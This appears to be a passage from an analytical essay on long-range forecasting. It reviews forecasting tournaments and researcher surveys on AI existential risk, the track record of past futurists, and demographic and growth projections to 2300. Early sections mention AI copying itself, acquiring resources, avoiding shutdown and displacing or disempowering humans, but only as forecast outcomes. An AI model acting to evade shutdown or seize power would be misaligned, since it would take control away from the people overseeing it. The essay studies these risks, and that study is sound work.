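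The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum, and held video calls every two weeks in which each person had to summarise the other's views. Afterwards the two groups could describe each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the dispute.

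The sceptics and the concerned group barely converged on the main question, which was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release.

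The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. One of the best they found was a conclusion by METR or a similar organisation that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning whether this happens would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if METR found these abilities, but their median estimate of the chance of that was only 1%. If METR found nothing by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to about 23%. On these estimates, most of the disagreement about 2100 will remain after 2030.

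Questions about other outcomes, some of them much further off, gave a different picture:

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

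Both groups thought it very likely that powerful AI, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would arrive this century, although they could still differ by decades about when. They disagreed more about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group's median forecast was that AI would displace humans as the main force in the world in 2045, 181 years before 2226. The sceptics' median was 2450, which is more than two centuries after 2226 and would be 350 years after powerful AI even if it arrived as late as 2100.

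The growth forecasts differ in the same way. The highest probability any sceptic gave to a year of 15% growth by 2070 was 11.2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 15%, so the two ranges don't overlap. Ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some participants saw it as a sign that people had learned to control very capable AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

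The sceptics expected such a slow transition because they thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that machines would acquire physical skills later than mental ones. They also thought developers might run out of useful training data, and that people might find AI too expensive or decide not to use it widely. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% among the concerned participants. Some expected humans and AI to merge so gradually that it would be unclear which was in charge.

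These are good reasons to expect a delay of decades. Robotics and slow adoption seem less likely to explain a delay of three and a half centuries, unless a decision against deploying AI lasted about that long. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the gap sceptics expect between powerful AI and AI in charge among its unanswered questions.

### How far the disagreement is about timing

The 1,000-year figures come from an extra survey that a participant suggested. It counted three kinds of severe harm from AI: extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. Participants divided the probability between periods:

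| When severe harm first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The concerned participants evidently think that most of the danger from AI will have passed if humanity gets through this century. The sceptics think the risk will last much longer, and they forecast the most danger in the 22nd century. Adding the first two rows puts the chance of severe harm by 2200, close to the 2226 horizon, at roughly 20% for the sceptics and 38% for the concerned group. These sums are approximate because each figure is a separate median, and the sceptics' four medians add up to about 110%.

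Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree less over longer periods and a wider range of harms. The groups do seem to differ more about when some kind of severe harm will happen than about whether it will. But the shift from 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group to 30% and 40% reflects both a later deadline and a wider definition of harm. If only the definition widens and the deadline stays at 2100, the ratio of the concerned group's estimate to the sceptics' falls from roughly 170 to less than five, but the gap grows from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the deadline to 3023 as well reduces the ratio to 1.3 and the gap to 10 points. The wider definition therefore accounts for most of the fall in the ratio, but the gap in percentage points narrows only because of the extra time.

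The groups may therefore still disagree about whether AI will ever kill everyone. A sceptic could expect AI to make people miserable in 2600 and still see almost no chance that it ends humanity. The concerned group put the chance of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 at 12%, while the sceptics put it at 0.02%. Three of the eleven sceptics also differed from the concerned group about whether AI would ever displace humans. They answered "never" when asked for the year, which implies that they gave it less than an even chance of ever happening.

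The sample was also very small, at twenty-two people. The date of 2450 is the median of eleven answers, which makes it one person's answer, and replacing a single sceptic might have moved it a long way. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap partly reflects the selection, and their medians don't represent superforecasters or AI experts in general. No one has established that forecasting skill carries over to such distant dates. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, questions were open for an average of 214 days.

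Much of the dispute comes from what each group treats as normal. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. One reader replying to the institute's post argued that if a complicated argument fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record, it is probably too weak to outweigh the poor record of such arguments. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because history contains no examples. Both points are fair, but neither helps much in choosing a number between 0.12% and 20%. The Olympiad result is weak evidence against assuming slow change, at least in what AI can do.

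### Two dates from the same survey

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part in the 2023 round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes. The 69-year gap mentioned earlier comes from that round, which asked both when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans and when every occupation will be fully automatable. The rounds before and after it also left wide gaps between the dates by which the combined forecasts give a 50% chance:

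| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is puzzling because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Slow diffusion can't explain it, since both questions concern what machines could do, regardless of whether employers use them. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of trust, responsibility and a human presence, or of a particular job that they can't imagine a machine doing. According to the survey paper, the reason for such a large gap is unclear, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. The two sets of answers can't both be sound forecasts of the same technology. Anyone choosing among the five arrival cases would start near 2050 based on the task question and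 near 2100 based on the occupation question.

The researchers' forecasts were much more consistent for the earliest plausible dates. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecasts gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and of automating every occupation by 2037, only ten years later. Most of the inconsistency is in the later dates, which matter most to a forecast of the next two centuries.

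Those later dates also depend heavily on how analysts process the answers. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose a researcher gives a 6% chance within ten years, 11% within 20 and 25% within 50. A curve with the same chance every year fits her answers and reaches 50% after about 120 years. A curve that levels off at 40% could fit them nearly as well and would never reach 50%. She gave no forecast beyond 50 years, so the analyst's choice of curve determines whether and when her forecast reaches 50%.

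The occupation date has also been unstable. It moved 48 years earlier between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were only fourteen months apart. The 2023 date came from just 774 responses, and individual respondents disagreed widely. A date this unstable is weak evidence for choosing between arrival in 2100 and arrival in 2150.

### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts conducted its fourth survey of researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the main results. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI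 Impacts samples from.

The low response rate would matter most if people who worry about AI were more likely to reply. AI Impacts checked the 2023 round for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. The age of the answers is a more definite problem, because the 2042 date for machines doing every task reflects what researchers thought before the events of 2025 and 2026. That date is still eight years earlier than the conditional median for AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its panel in spring 2026, so newer forecasts don't always predict earlier dates.

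The survey also asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to the general version was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

These figures are much higher than the tournament's, where the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but the general question had no deadline and also included futures in which people survive but lose power. The distinction matters greatly for a description of 2226, because extinction would leave no people, while disempowerment could leave billions living under AI rule. The combined figure doesn't show how respondents divided their probability between the two.

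Critics also object to the question itself. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American article about the 2023 survey, raises the complaint that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival. Another study gives this some support. According to Portfolio, when more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The results are compatible, since a person can give a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about something else. But an open question measures what people already have in mind, while a direct question produces a number even from someone who has never thought about the matter. The 10% is best read as evidence that many researchers do not rule out a disaster, and the exact figure deserves little trust.

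AI Impacts came closest to asking whether the arrival date matters when it asked researchers what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. They split evenly between a faster pace (34%) and a slower one (34%), while 29% preferred the current pace. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. The question covered only five years, a small part of the range between arrival in 2030 and arrival in 2150.

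## How earlier forecasts of 25 to 200 years turned out

People have been making forecasts of 25 to 200 years for more than a century, and some have reached their target dates. These are the only direct evidence of how well anyone can predict 25, 50 or 100 years ahead. They come from a period in which machines did not do most of the work, so they are a better guide to futures in which advanced AI arrives late than to ones in which it arrives early.

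### Keynes, Kahn and Clarke

John Maynard Keynes published "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" in 1930, as the Depression was getting worse. He forecast that within a hundred years the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, which means growth of about 1.4 to 2.1% a year. With four years left, output per head is roughly five times its 1930 level in Britain and six times in the United States. The forecast held even though Keynes was wrong to assume that there would be no important wars and no important increase in population.

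Keynes also thought a fifteen-hour week might be enough to share out the remaining work. A full-time British worker did about 47 hours a week around 1930 and does about 37 now, so hours have fallen by only about a third as much as he expected. The share of a lifetime spent at work has fallen further, because people study for longer and more of them live to retire. Keynes was right about how rich people would become, but they took most of the gain as income rather than leisure. Anyone who expects AI wealth to bring a life of leisure is making the same inference, although people would have less choice if machines left them no paid work.

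Herman Kahn, William Brown and Leon Martel of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, forecast twice as far ahead in *The Next 200 Years* (1976). They expected growth to slow gradually as the world became rich. Their central figures for 2176 allowed for errors in either direction of a factor of two for population, three for output per head and five for total output. The table uses their 1975 dollars. Its output figures for 2026 are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying their 1976 figure by the four- to fivefold growth since then.

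| | 1976 | 2026 | Forecast for 2176 | Range for 2176 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 4.1 billion | 8.3 billion | 15 billion | 7.5 to 30 billion |
| World output | $5.5 trillion | $22 to 27 trillion | $300 trillion | $60 to 1,500 trillion |
| Output per head | $1,300 | $2,700 to 3,300 | $20,000 | $6,700 to 60,000 |

Fifty years on, the output forecast looks reasonable. Output would reach $300 trillion by 2176 if it grew about 1.7% a year from now, well below the recent rate of about 3%. The central population forecast looks too high, since the United Nations now expects a peak of a little over 10 billion this century. But both forecasts had ranges so wide that they are unlikely to prove wrong. The world's population has already passed the lower limit, and output would reach its lower limit with growth of less than 1% a year.

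The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke included a timetable of technological forecasts up to 2100 in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He expected a Moon landing around 1970 and landings on other planets around 1980, and both happened slightly early. The global library he forecast for about 2000 is a fair description of the web. He also expected fusion power around 1990 and colonies on other planets around 2000, but no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid today, and nobody has travelled much farther than the Moon. Clarke was writing during the space race and assumed that its pace would continue, but governments cut spending on space once the race was over.

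The later entries include control of gravity around 2050, machines more intelligent than people around 2080, and immortality by the end of the century. Clarke's date for machine intelligence may prove too late, since the expert panel's median for AGI is about thirty years earlier. His errors on space and energy were all dates that were too early. A reader in 1962 who knew that half the predictions would fail could not easily have identified which ones.

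### What experts foresaw in world politics

Three famous forecasts can't show whether some people are better than others at long-range forecasting. The best test comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who in 1988 and 1997 asked small groups of forecasters about events up to 25 years away. The last of those questions came due in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

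Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions break away. They spent roughly a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as specialists if they had worked on the subject professionally, and compared them with well-educated forecasters from outside the field.

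They scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is called a Brier score. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. These are the scores for the 25-year forecasts:

| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Using the true average rate | Assuming no change |
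|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders and secession | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The third column is a demanding comparison because it gives every country the rate of change that actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. Forecasters still beat it on average, and specialists beat it easily on nuclear weapons. Specialists gave an average chance of 72% when a country did go nuclear within 25 years and 9% when it didn't, while the others gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialist knowledge made no difference to accuracy.

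This is evidence of foresight over 25 years. Tetlock had earlier written in *Superforecasting* that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics ten years out, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. But the result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period, and the last two count twice because both groups answered questions about them. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. They concede that any predictability they found came from asking easy questions in a placid period of history.

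They fitted curves to the growth in error and extended them. On those curves, just after 50 years, forecasts about borders become no better than answering 50% to every question, while the specialists' nuclear forecasts are still much better than that at 100 years. Each curve is based on only three time points, so the 100-year figure is little more than a guess.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. These estimates have more in common with AI forecasts because a nuclear war would be so far outside experience. The specialists put the chance of war within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out before 2007. People who give low odds to an unprecedented event always look wiser until it happens, and this includes those who doubt that AI will transform the world.

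The two groups also handled long periods differently. If the risk stays constant, a 5% chance per decade adds up to 40% over a century, which is what the specialists gave on average. A 13% chance per decade adds up to about 75%, but the other forecasters gave only 42%. Their ten-year and hundred-year answers can both be right only if the risk falls steeply later on. The same calculation can be used to check what a small yearly chance of disaster from AI adds up to by 2226.

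### Old forecasts that nobody can mark

Tetlock designed his questions to have clear answers. Most old forecasts are much harder to assess, as Muehlhauser found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He searched on behalf of Open Philanthropy for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new one. His main conclusion was that it is difficult to learn much of value from any of these studies.

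The first difficulty in judging old forecasts is that some are too vague to score. In 1964 forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer that beats the world champion would count, or a program that does well on IQ tests and can do nothing else. Forecasters that year also predicted wide access to a central data store between 1971 and 1991, which is true or false depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check. A 1980 forecast predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but sources define a city differently and none had figures for that year.

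Muehlhauser's other complaints apply even to forecasts that someone can score. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so researchers can't tell whether someone who was right half the time had claimed 50% confidence, which would be accurate, or 90%, which would be far too high. Researchers also seldom have a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, to help them tell hard forecasts from easy ones. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because even the organisers of the best-known exercises never checked the results. Past studies also rarely show which methods made forecasts better, and past questions may not resemble the ones people care about now.

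The shortage of resolved forecasts is especially acute for AGI, where Sarma and colleagues point out that there are none to calibrate against. The closest substitutes are shorter-term questions about AI progress, such as those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where both superforecasters and experts underestimated how fast AI would progress.

### Two readings of the futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics answered that people have always been bad at predicting the long-run future. To test that claim, he paid Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he picked them by searching for the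 phrase "Big Three". Because they were famous for their stories, he hoped their reputations would not depend on whether their predictions had been right.

Arb collected 475 essays, books and interviews, about a third of the non-fiction by Clarke, Asimov and Heinlein. It picked out every prediction it could find about technology or its effects, marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated how surprising each would have seemed at the time. Among predictions at least 30 years ahead that had a clear result, Clarke got 47% right, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%. On the most surprising ones, Clarke got 14 out of 24 right, Asimov 10 out of 21 and Heinlein 1 out of 17.

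In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. In the same year, Clarke forecast that perhaps within fifty years people would be able to reach their friends anywhere on Earth and do business from Bali as easily as from London. In 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983.

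Karnofsky thinks Asimov's forecasts look impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's poor. He thinks these casual guesses did about as well as one might expect, and that today's AI forecasts deserve more trust because they draw on surveys, explicit probabilities and thousands of hours of research. He argues that even if the AI forecasts turned out no better than the science-fiction writers' guesses, they would be good enough to take seriously.

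The programmer Dan Luu reached a very different view by checking the predictions of well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia. Many were too vague or too distant to score. Of the predictions he could score, 10% of Patrick Dixon's were right, 7% of Ray Kurzweil's and 3% of Michio Kaku's. Luu found that the futurists tended to rely on one or two big ideas, to know their subjects only superficially, and to count their successes while ignoring their failures.

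Luu found that people with deep knowledge of one field made more accurate predictions. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of his 2004 predictions right, though most of them looked only five to ten years ahead. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s foresaw much of how the internet would develop. Luu chose these examples from memory and admits this could bias the comparison.

The record of Kurzweil, the inventor best known for forecasting a technological "singularity", illustrates how much a forecaster's measured accuracy depends on who grades the predictions. An admirer credited him with 86% accuracy on 147 predictions, but Luu checked the Wikipedia list behind that claim and got 7%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments. One found that about half of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were right, and the other found that his predictions for 2019 were wrong almost three times as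 often as they were right.

Luu and Karnofsky are partly answering different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make interesting predictions with a decent chance of being true, and the record of Asimov and Clarke suggests they can. Luu asks whether anyone should rely on the resulting picture of the future, and a hit rate of 50% or less is poor support for doing so. He also rejects the idea that probabilities make modern forecasts more reliable. He thinks many writers reason as the old futurists did and add probabilities afterwards, though the probabilities should shape the analysis from the start.

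Heinlein was right about one surprising prediction in seventeen, or about 6%. Karnofsky claims that even a record like this would justify taking AI forecasts seriously. That claim goes too far as a point about accuracy. A 6% chance of a transformed world may well deserve attention, but only because so much would be at stake.

### Quantities, inventions and ways of life

The Arb scores also show which kinds of prediction tend to succeed. Arb separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting the first kind from the totals Karnofsky gives leaves the second:

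| Writer | What technology could do | Its interaction with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 right (51%) | 61 of 173 right (35%) |

All three writers did better on the technology itself. This may partly be because the technical questions were easier, since many of Clarke's predictions concern the details of rocketry. Still, the post *Futurism's Track Record* describes the same pattern after a wide reading of old predictions and histories of invention. Its author's impression is that futurists have been fairly good at judging what would become feasible, and better than educated people at the time, who almost always expected too little. But futurists were often too optimistic about dates and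 showed little ability to foresee long-term social consequences.

Arb's scores measure feasibility better than timing, because most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb gave these the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions, so a writer could get credit for an invention that arrived much later than he had in mind.

Other forecasts of social change have done no better than the forecast of a fifteen-hour week. Luu cites Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, who expected companies and governments to replace bureaucracies with fluid "adhocracies" between 1995 and 2020. Some companies loosened their hierarchies, but others used new technology to watch their staff more closely. Toffler also expected people to colonise the ocean long before 2000. Social change is harder to forecast than technology because an invention usually permits several ways of living, and which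 one people choose depends on politics, habit and what their neighbours do.

World totals have been easier to forecast. Muehlhauser quotes a 1980 forecast that the population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, and the true figure was about 3% lower. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. It rose from about 327 to about 370, so the forecast was right about the direction but overestimated the increase by about a quarter. Such totals combine the actions of billions of people, so individual surprises tend to cancel out. They also have momentum, since, for example, most of the parents of children born in 2000 were already alive in 1980.

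Forecasters who expected a sudden break in these totals did much worse. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. The death rate fell, and he later added the 1980s to the text. Kurzweil was too optimistic. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. He said life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year annually, but according to Luu the rise was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

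If these patterns held for another two centuries, a forecaster could say something useful about wealth in 2226 and much less about how people would live or who would govern them. But advanced AI might well upset forecasts of wealth more than any other forecasts.

### Famous forecasts and a single growth regime

Some forecasts became famous because they came true and others because they failed absurdly, while thousands of dull ones went out of print. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who think long-range forecasting works list a few prescient examples, and writers who think it is hopeless list a few disasters. Checking the forecasts of Keynes, Kahn and Clarke also relies on a biased sample, because all three are still well known.

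Better sampling only partly solves this. Karnofsky avoided choosing people for being right, but his sample is narrow: three writers of one generation and one trade, who lived through an unusual boom in rockets and electronics. Luu's list is probably biased the other way, toward failed forecasts, since people may become celebrated futurists by making bold claims, which usually fail. The true record of careful long-range forecasters probably lies between the two, but nobody has drawn the random sample needed to measure it.

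The other problem, which even a perfect sample would not fix, is that every forecast scored so far concerns a world in which people did most of the work and output per head in the leading economies grew by around 2% a year. Keynes did well because that growth continued. A forecaster in 1750 who extended the trend of the previous two centuries would have expected almost no growth in income and missed the industrial revolution. Kahn, Brown and Martel estimate that world output per head rose from about $200 in 1776 to $1,300 in 1976.

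The arrival date of advanced AI determines how long the record of earlier forecasts stays relevant. If advanced AI arrived in 2030 and brought growth of 30% a year, world output would pass the 1976 book's central figure for 2176 by about 2040 and the top of its range a few years later, so the forecast would fail completely after doing well for half a century. If AI arrived in 2150, forecasters could rely on ordinary trends for another 124 years. If it had not arrived by 2226, the record would apply throughout, though new causes of change could still appear. An early arrival without explosive growth would also leave much of the 1976 forecast intact for a long time.

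People have often predicted that the growth regime was about to change, and so far their timing has been wrong. The historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the rate at which coal output doubled, argued in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Shortly before the top speed of travel stopped rising, Toffler pointed to its increase from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit. These failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who extends a steep curve for decades without explaining what keeps it going. They are weaker evidence against the present case that AI will change growth, which includes a mechanism (machines that do the research themselves) and in some versions extends its curves for only a year or two. But Kurzweil also had a mechanism, that each technology would help to build the next, and most of his dates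 still passed without the changes he expected.

### Whether forecasters treat advanced AI as inevitable

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, place Adams early in a long tradition. They argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mostly about how history works, and that technical knowledge does little to settle them. They single out disagreements about whether intelligence is possible without a biological body, how far ahead a prediction can sensibly reach, and what path technology follows over the long run. An engineer who understands current AI systems in detail has no special authority on the last two.

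They call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and divide them into two groups. Those with the strong position hold that it will certainly come. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that the route to a singularity could not yet be predicted, but that this did not matter because the outcome was more certain. He later added that competition would drive people to build superintelligent machines, since whoever built them first would gain so much. Kurzweil goes further and calls the singularity humanity's destiny. He accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, but argues that a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He traces this pattern back to the beginning of the universe.

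Fisher and Severini have good grounds to object to Kurzweil's theory. It treats every slowdown as a pause before the next technology, which makes it very hard to refute, and Kurzweil kept it after many of the dates he derived from it had passed. They also worry that if companies and governments believe someone is bound to build AGI, each has a reason to build it first, which makes AGI more likely to be built.

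Weak transformationalists reply that they never claimed certainty. Fisher and Severini give the example of Bostrom, who in 2009 made the transformation depend on continued technological development and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed. Most of the arrival forecasts described earlier also leave room for advanced AI to arrive very late or not at all.

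Fisher and Severini doubt that this fully answers the criticism. They think assumptions about the direction of history can survive in the work of people who reject the strong position, and they find signs of this in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A forecaster may give a probability for the arrival date, then spend the rest of the analysis on worlds in which AI has arrived and gradually stop considering the others. This is a fair criticism of much of the writing on AI, but it isn't evidence that AI won't arrive. The record also gives little support to critics who think transformation is impossible, because educated people have often underestimated what would become feasible.

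## Population and economic projections that leave AI out

If advanced AI arrives in 2150, or still hasn't arrived by 2226, people will go on doing most of the work for at least another century. Ordinary economic growth and birth rates will determine much of what the world looks like. Writers on AI rarely describe such a world in detail. Much of the research on it comes from climate economists, who need to estimate how many people will be alive in 2200 or 2300, and how rich they will be, to put a price on the damage from today's emissions.

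### Small growth rates over 200 years

Output doubles about every 70 years if it grows by 1% a year, every 35 years at 2%, and every 23 years at 3%. Over 200 years, these rates multiply output by about 7, 52 and 369. The table shows the size of the economy relative to 2026, both when AI arrives in each of the four dated cases and in 2226 without AI.

| Year | Growth of 1% | Growth of 2% | Growth of 3% |
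|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.04 times | 1.08 times | 1.13 times |
| 2050 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 2100 | 2.1 times | 4.3 times | 8.9 times |
| 2150 | 3.4 times | 12 times | 39 times |
| 2226 | 7.3 times | 52 times | 369 times |

The later advanced AI arrives, the more a long-run forecast depends on ordinary economic growth. Growth before a 2030 arrival barely matters, but by 2150 the world could be three times as rich as it is now or nearly forty times, even without AI. Both figures assume growth rates that countries have sustained for decades. A forecast in which AI never arrives depends almost entirely on ordinary growth.

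### How researchers project to 2300

The social cost of carbon is the economic cost, in dollars, of emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The gas stays in the atmosphere for so long that the calculation has to cover two or three centuries, but most projections stop at 2100. The US government used to handle this by taking five scenarios for this century and assuming that growth in population and output would then fall in a straight line to zero in 2300. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021), a project of the American research institute Resources for the Future, replaced those scenarios with probability distributions.

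The researchers started from the method that the United Nations uses for its population forecasts to 2100. A statistical model projects births, deaths and migration in each country by age and sex, across a thousand or more random futures. The researchers extended the model to 2300 and showed the results to nine demographers, who thought the range was too narrow. The model's 95% interval for world fertility in 2300 went no lower than 1.66 children per woman, but the demographers considered 1.2 a more plausible lower limit. The researchers widened the range by letting fertility drift up or down worldwide.

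The economic projections are based on the model in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019). The model uses data on output per head in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. It splits each country's path into a global trend, which follows the rich countries, and the country's own distance from that trend. Poor countries tend to catch up, but often so slowly that it is barely visible in a century of data. The model also allows the growth rate of the global trend to change gradually.

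The model's median forecast is for world output per head to grow by 2.0% a year over the hundred years after 2017, with a 67% interval from 1.1% to 3.0%. People in 2118 would then be about seven times as rich as people in 2017, with a range from three to 19 times. The width of that range depends heavily on how far the long-run growth rate strays from its average. The data provide very little information about this, so Müller and colleagues had to choose a plausible range of values themselves.

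Nobody has enough data to test models of this kind over 200 years, but there is some evidence that they give reliable ranges over shorter periods. Müller and colleagues fitted theirs to data up to 1977 and compared its forecasts with what happened over the following decades. About half the countries ended up in the bottom quarter of their predicted range relative to the global trend, so the forecasts were too optimistic. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did better. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested simpler statistical models up to 50 years ahead. For growth in output per head, several models' 68% intervals contained the true figure about 68% of the time in the median country. *Deflating macroeconomics?* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a study that found some simple models reasonably well calibrated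 at 10 and 25 years.

Rennert and colleagues therefore combined the model with expert judgement. In 2019 and 2020 they interviewed ten growth economists, including Daron Acemoglu, Robert Gordon and Charles Jones, for about two hours each. The economists gave a median and a range for output per head in the rich countries in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They also answered eleven questions whose answers the interviewers already knew, and the team gave more weight to those who judged their own uncertainty well. Most expected slower growth than in the past hundred years. The team kept the model's 2,000 simulated paths but changed the probability of each to match the experts' views. The weight on those views rose steadily from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2200.

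The experts thought growth was highly unlikely to average more than 4% a year or less than zero over the long run. The table shows what those two rates would mean for incomes, along with the project's median forecasts for population, emissions and temperature.

| | 2100 | 2200 | 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | Near its peak of just over 10 billion | Roughly level, before a slight decline | 7.5 billion, with a 90% interval from 2.8 to 20.5 billion |
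| Rich-country output per head at 0% and 4% growth, compared with 2020 | 1 to 23 times | 1 to 1,200 times | 1 to 59,000 times |
| Net carbon dioxide emissions | About half the 2021 level | Lower | Close to zero but still positive |
| Warming since 1850–1900 | Nearly 2.6°C | Higher than in 2100 | Higher again |

The income range for 2300 is so wide that we can infer almost nothing from it about how people would live. The population range is much narrower, but earlier projections show that it depends heavily on the method. In 2004 the United Nations published scenarios for 2300 that ranged from 2.3 to 36.4 billion people. Another team's later scenarios ranged from zero to 86 billion. That range was so wide partly because each scenario assumed that fertility would move in the same direction everywhere.

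### How the projections treat technological breaks

The model by Müller and colleagues does not allow for a sudden break in growth. It lets growth drift by roughly as much as it did in the 20th century, and its data begin long after the industrial revolution. The interviews allowed more for surprises. The economists most often cited rapid technological progress as a reason for high growth and climate change as a reason for low growth. Some of the widest ranges came from people who had considered unprecedented events.

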